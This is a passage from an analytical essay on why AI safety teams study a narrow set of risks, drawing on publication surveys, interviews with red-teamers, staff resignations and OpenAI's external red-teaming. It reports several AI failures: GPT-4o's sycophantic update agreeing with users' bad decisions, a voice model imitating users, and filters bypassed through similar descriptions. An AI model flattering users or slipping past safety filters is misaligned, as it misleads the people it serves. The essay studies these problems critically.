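Much of the missing work probably appeared elsewhere. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and safety researchers often publish in preprints and on web forums. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why they avoid the usual conferences. Transformer reports that one reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

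In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to include this work. They took 383 safety papers from an earlier review, added 1,397 from individual researchers and a list of 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and compared these with 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences. The safety papers were mostly about anticipating risks from AI's growing abilities, while the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened. Both sets of papers raised concerns about transparency, weak governance and research that others can't reproduce.

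So Silva's choice of conferences doesn't fully explain the difference in emphasis. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose organisations already known for safety work and left out papers about particular uses of AI, such as running electrical grids. Those are the papers that engineers, doctors and other specialists are most likely to write, so leaving them out would make the field look more uniform.

Neither collection shows what an AI company does internally. A team might spend one month testing whether a model helps with bioweapons, another investigating fraud by users and a third writing a paper about interpretability, but only the paper would appear in the count. OpenAI has tracked biological risk since 2023, yet only one of the conference papers in Silva's six-year collection was mainly about biorisk.

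### When a narrow focus is deliberate

A team may know about many dangers and still choose to study only a few. Colleagues who agree on what they are worried about save time because they can start an experiment without first debating whether the danger exists. Transformer quotes Alex Altair, a researcher who was recruiting for a new team, as saying that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI.

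Severity is another reason to concentrate. A danger with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people has the same expected toll as one that is certain to kill 1,000. Many people in alignment research believe AI could kill everyone. Bristow and colleagues describe their worry that working only on present-day harms would be like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Someone who shares that belief should probably want most safety staff to work on loss of control.

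Still, this argument doesn't justify putting everyone on the same subject. The fiftieth researcher to look for deception inside a model will probably add less than the first to ask how a model could disrupt hospitals. A team also can't deliberately set aside a danger it never thought of, so a company that says its focus is deliberate could support the claim by showing which dangers its staff considered and why they rejected them.

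Google DeepMind's safety team partly passes this test, since Farquhar and Shah openly acknowledge a cost of its focus on future systems.

### Other explanations for a narrow agenda

Safety staff mostly work on what their employer assigns them. Silva notes that leading developers' safety frameworks nearly all cover the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's, which includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which includes harm from ordinary use. A company whose framework lists biological weapons will hire biologists to study them. In that case the agenda determines who is on the team, but an outsider could easily conclude that the team determined the agenda.

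Commercial pressure can also narrow the range of risks a team studies. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety because falling behind is so damaging. An understaffed team will drop whatever seems least urgent, even if its members have thought of many other dangers.

Some dangers are also much easier to measure than others. A researcher can try 10,000 attacks on a model overnight and count how many succeed. Finding out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier means recruiting volunteers, paying them and following them for months. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents broadly agreed that research on people is valuable. The biggest obstacles to doing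 it were a lack of time, money and access to participants.

But Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers tended to value such research less than others did and worked less often with people from other disciplines. This is some of the best evidence that a team's composition affects what it studies, since two researchers with the same budget might spend it differently because of their training. However, about 71% of those surveyed worked in universities. An AI company has more money and millions of users, so it should be able to study people more easily if its managers want to.

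The figures for ethics papers also suggest that both explanations are partly right. Only about one in ten of those papers studied people, although many of the researchers presumably thought it was very important to do so. Cost probably explains much of that, but it doesn't explain why the share of safety papers that studied people was roughly a tenth as large. That difference could reflect training, the definition of safety or the questions researchers chose.

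Secrecy affects both what the public sees and what staff study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched draft papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected a refusal sometimes avoided the project. There are also good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed paper on how a model could help someone make a virus might help that person.

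A company could test these explanations by privately asking its safety staff which risks they would study if they had a free year. Hiring people with different backgrounds would probably help if the answers covered only the existing agenda, but if staff listed many neglected risks, the company would learn more by changing their assignments.

### Did OpenAI overlook sycophancy?

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case for comparing these explanations, because the company described what staff knew, measured and decided. Staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk, but they missed that this version was unusually sycophantic.

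The flaw probably came from several changes that had each looked useful. During training, a model gets rewards for good answers and learns to produce more of them. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

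The tests then failed to catch the flattery. A trial of whether users like a model is poorly suited to finding flattery, since users may well like being flattered. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and someone who asks a chatbot to approve a bad decision isn't malicious. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

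The company already employed people who studied a closely related danger, so hiring more of them would have made little difference unless it had also used their tests to decide whether to launch.

Composition may have mattered more among the people who tried the model by hand. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know its rules for model behaviour very well. Some thought the new version felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. A crisis counsellor might have asked it about stopping medication or cutting off a relative, and might have recognised that its agreement was dangerous. OpenAI admits that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus.

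Managers at OpenAI launched the update even though testers had said it felt slightly off, a decision the company now calls wrong. A report that the model had told a tester to stop taking their medication would have been much harder to overrule, and a more varied group of testers might have produced one.

On this evidence, poor measurement was the main failure, and a different mix of testers might have partly made up for it. OpenAI mostly promised to change its procedures. It said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. None of the changes it announced involved hiring people from other fields, though early trials by volunteers could bring in some of the knowledge such people would have.

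### How organisations lose a concern after someone raises it

Managers at OpenAI at least heard their testers' doubts, but *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes workplaces where concerns were less likely to reach managers. The study interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects.

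Eleven interviewees said red-teaming started only after developers had built the software, when fixing a basic flaw would require expensive rework and delay the release. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defending team win.

Another tester worked for an outside firm on AI weather-forecasting software. The testers found a way to pause the system's sensors and make it produce false disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might be amusing enough to promote the product on social media. Once they understood how serious the flaw was, they angrily ordered the testers to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The managers would have responded the same way to a different mix of testers.

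In other cases, testers' assignments limited what they could look for. At a social media company, a team discussed only the banned keywords managers had given it. An expert who tested a government chatbot got a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot use them. An employee at an online shop described a policy of being the second-least compliant company on AI safety, to avoid regulators' attention without hurting sales.

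Red-teamers often had little power. One government project assigned six junior testers to face 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern may notice as much as a senior colleague, but is easier to ignore when raising a new concern.

The interviews also provide some support for varied hiring. One researcher said that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model look for flaws that follow from the training and become less creative. But expertise from another field wasn't always enough. Psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot recommended standard questionnaires, but these confused or annoyed users when they came from an AI. Like other newcomers, the psychologists needed time to learn how people behave with chatbots.

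Ren and colleagues found some interviewees by asking others to recommend them, so they may be more alike than red-teamers in general. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience. The interviews show several ways an organisation can lose a concern, but not how often this happens, especially at American AI companies.

### Whether departures make a team more alike

People write a company's remits and launch rules, so these may depend on who works there. Benjamin Schneider took a strong form of this view. In his attraction-selection-attrition theory, organisations attract, select and keep similar people. Jackson, Brett and colleagues explain that he offered the theory as an antidote to explanations based on technology, structure and surroundings. Jackson and Chung quote him as saying that people's attributes "are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

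If Schneider is right, the explanations above are more closely tied to hiring than they seem. A company may reward speed because its founders valued it and hired managers who agreed. But that would be a reason to change who runs the company, since adding a fraud investigator to the safety team would leave the same people in charge of launches.

The evidence for the theory is mixed, as the studies of bank executives and job offers showed. Schneider and colleagues did find that managers in the same organisation had similar personalities, but this could be because people grow more alike as they work together.

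Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and was now leaving the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). This looks like the attrition stage, in which someone tries two similar organisations, fits neither and leaves.

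Before resigning from Anthropic, Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on the safety staff. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key employees who stayed also publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, is a clearer case. Benton shared Coxon's fears but blamed competition across the industry rather than a bad fit with colleagues. Other departures include David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI and the company's dismissal of three safety researchers. These people all attracted publicity, however, and nobody has published a comparison of the safety staff who left with those who stayed.

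In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) describes playing down the dangers for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. If employees do the same, a researcher who joins a company to warn it about risks may gradually stop noticing them.

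Following Bengio's advice could also make the remaining teams more alike. Suppose a safety team of 40 includes ten people who think the company is moving recklessly. Each year, 30% of them and 10% of the rest of the team leave, and the company fills every vacancy. If a quarter of the new hires share the worry, the worried group falls from 25% of the team to about 18% after two years. If only a tenth do, because other worried people have stopped applying, it falls to about 15%.

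If employees worried about the company's pace left, it would be harder to argue for delaying a launch, but the effect on which dangers the team notices is less certain. Ten people who all fear runaway AI may notice much the same things, and colleagues who are calmer about the pace may notice them too. The team loses coverage only if someone who leaves was the only person to notice a particular danger. Losing its only toxicologist could therefore reduce coverage more than several well-publicized resignations.

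### What outside testers can and cannot add

A company can also get new perspectives without hiring anyone permanently. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI brings in outside experts to test its models. The company decides which subjects to test, chooses the testers, gives them a version of the model and writes their instructions. The testers record what they find and how serious it seems.

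Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying the group by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. The mix depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and models that seek power or act independently. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias were more important. Changing the group for each product is much more flexible than hiring staff, since a company could bring in a toxicologist for two weeks and a specialist in Kenyan elections for the next two.

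Outsiders have found real problems through red-teaming. Red-teamers who tested GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. This could help someone impersonate the user, and OpenAI built safeguards and tests for it. Testers of an earlier image generator found that they could get sexual images past its filters by describing something that looked similar.

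Insiders usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they know what the model can do and have seen the early results. Suppose staff already notice risks 1 to 5 and ask outsiders to examine an area that contains risks 1 to 6. An outsider who would have noticed risks 5 to 9 can add only risk 6. If the same person were free to choose what to examine, they could add risks 6 to 9.

Ahmad and colleagues write that outside experts can broaden the areas tested, and that OpenAI often gives them open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks. Because instructions affect red-teaming results so much, this freedom probably matters as much as the testers' varied backgrounds.

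Company staff also decide when to consult outside experts, and even an excellent panel of psychiatrists can't warn about a model it hasn't been shown. OpenAI uses external red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. It expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so its usual practice probably didn't call for outside testers.

After red-teaming, OpenAI's staff check whether the behaviour testers found breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. The most original findings are the least likely to fit an existing policy, so they depend most on the staff's judgement. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red-teaming needs outside standards for how much risk is too much, and ways to hold companies accountable for what testers find.

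Independent evaluators may have more say over what they examine. One of them, METR, which Benton is joining, evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it has hired from organisations linked to effective altruism. METR's staff can disagree with a company's managers more freely than the company's employees can, but they may share many of the company safety team's assumptions.

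A pharmacist on an OpenAI red team brings a different background but has little control over the questions. A company could give such testers some paid time to examine whatever they liked, and agree beforehand to publish their list of concerns, except for details that would help attackers. Outsiders could then see which concerns the company had heard and rejected.
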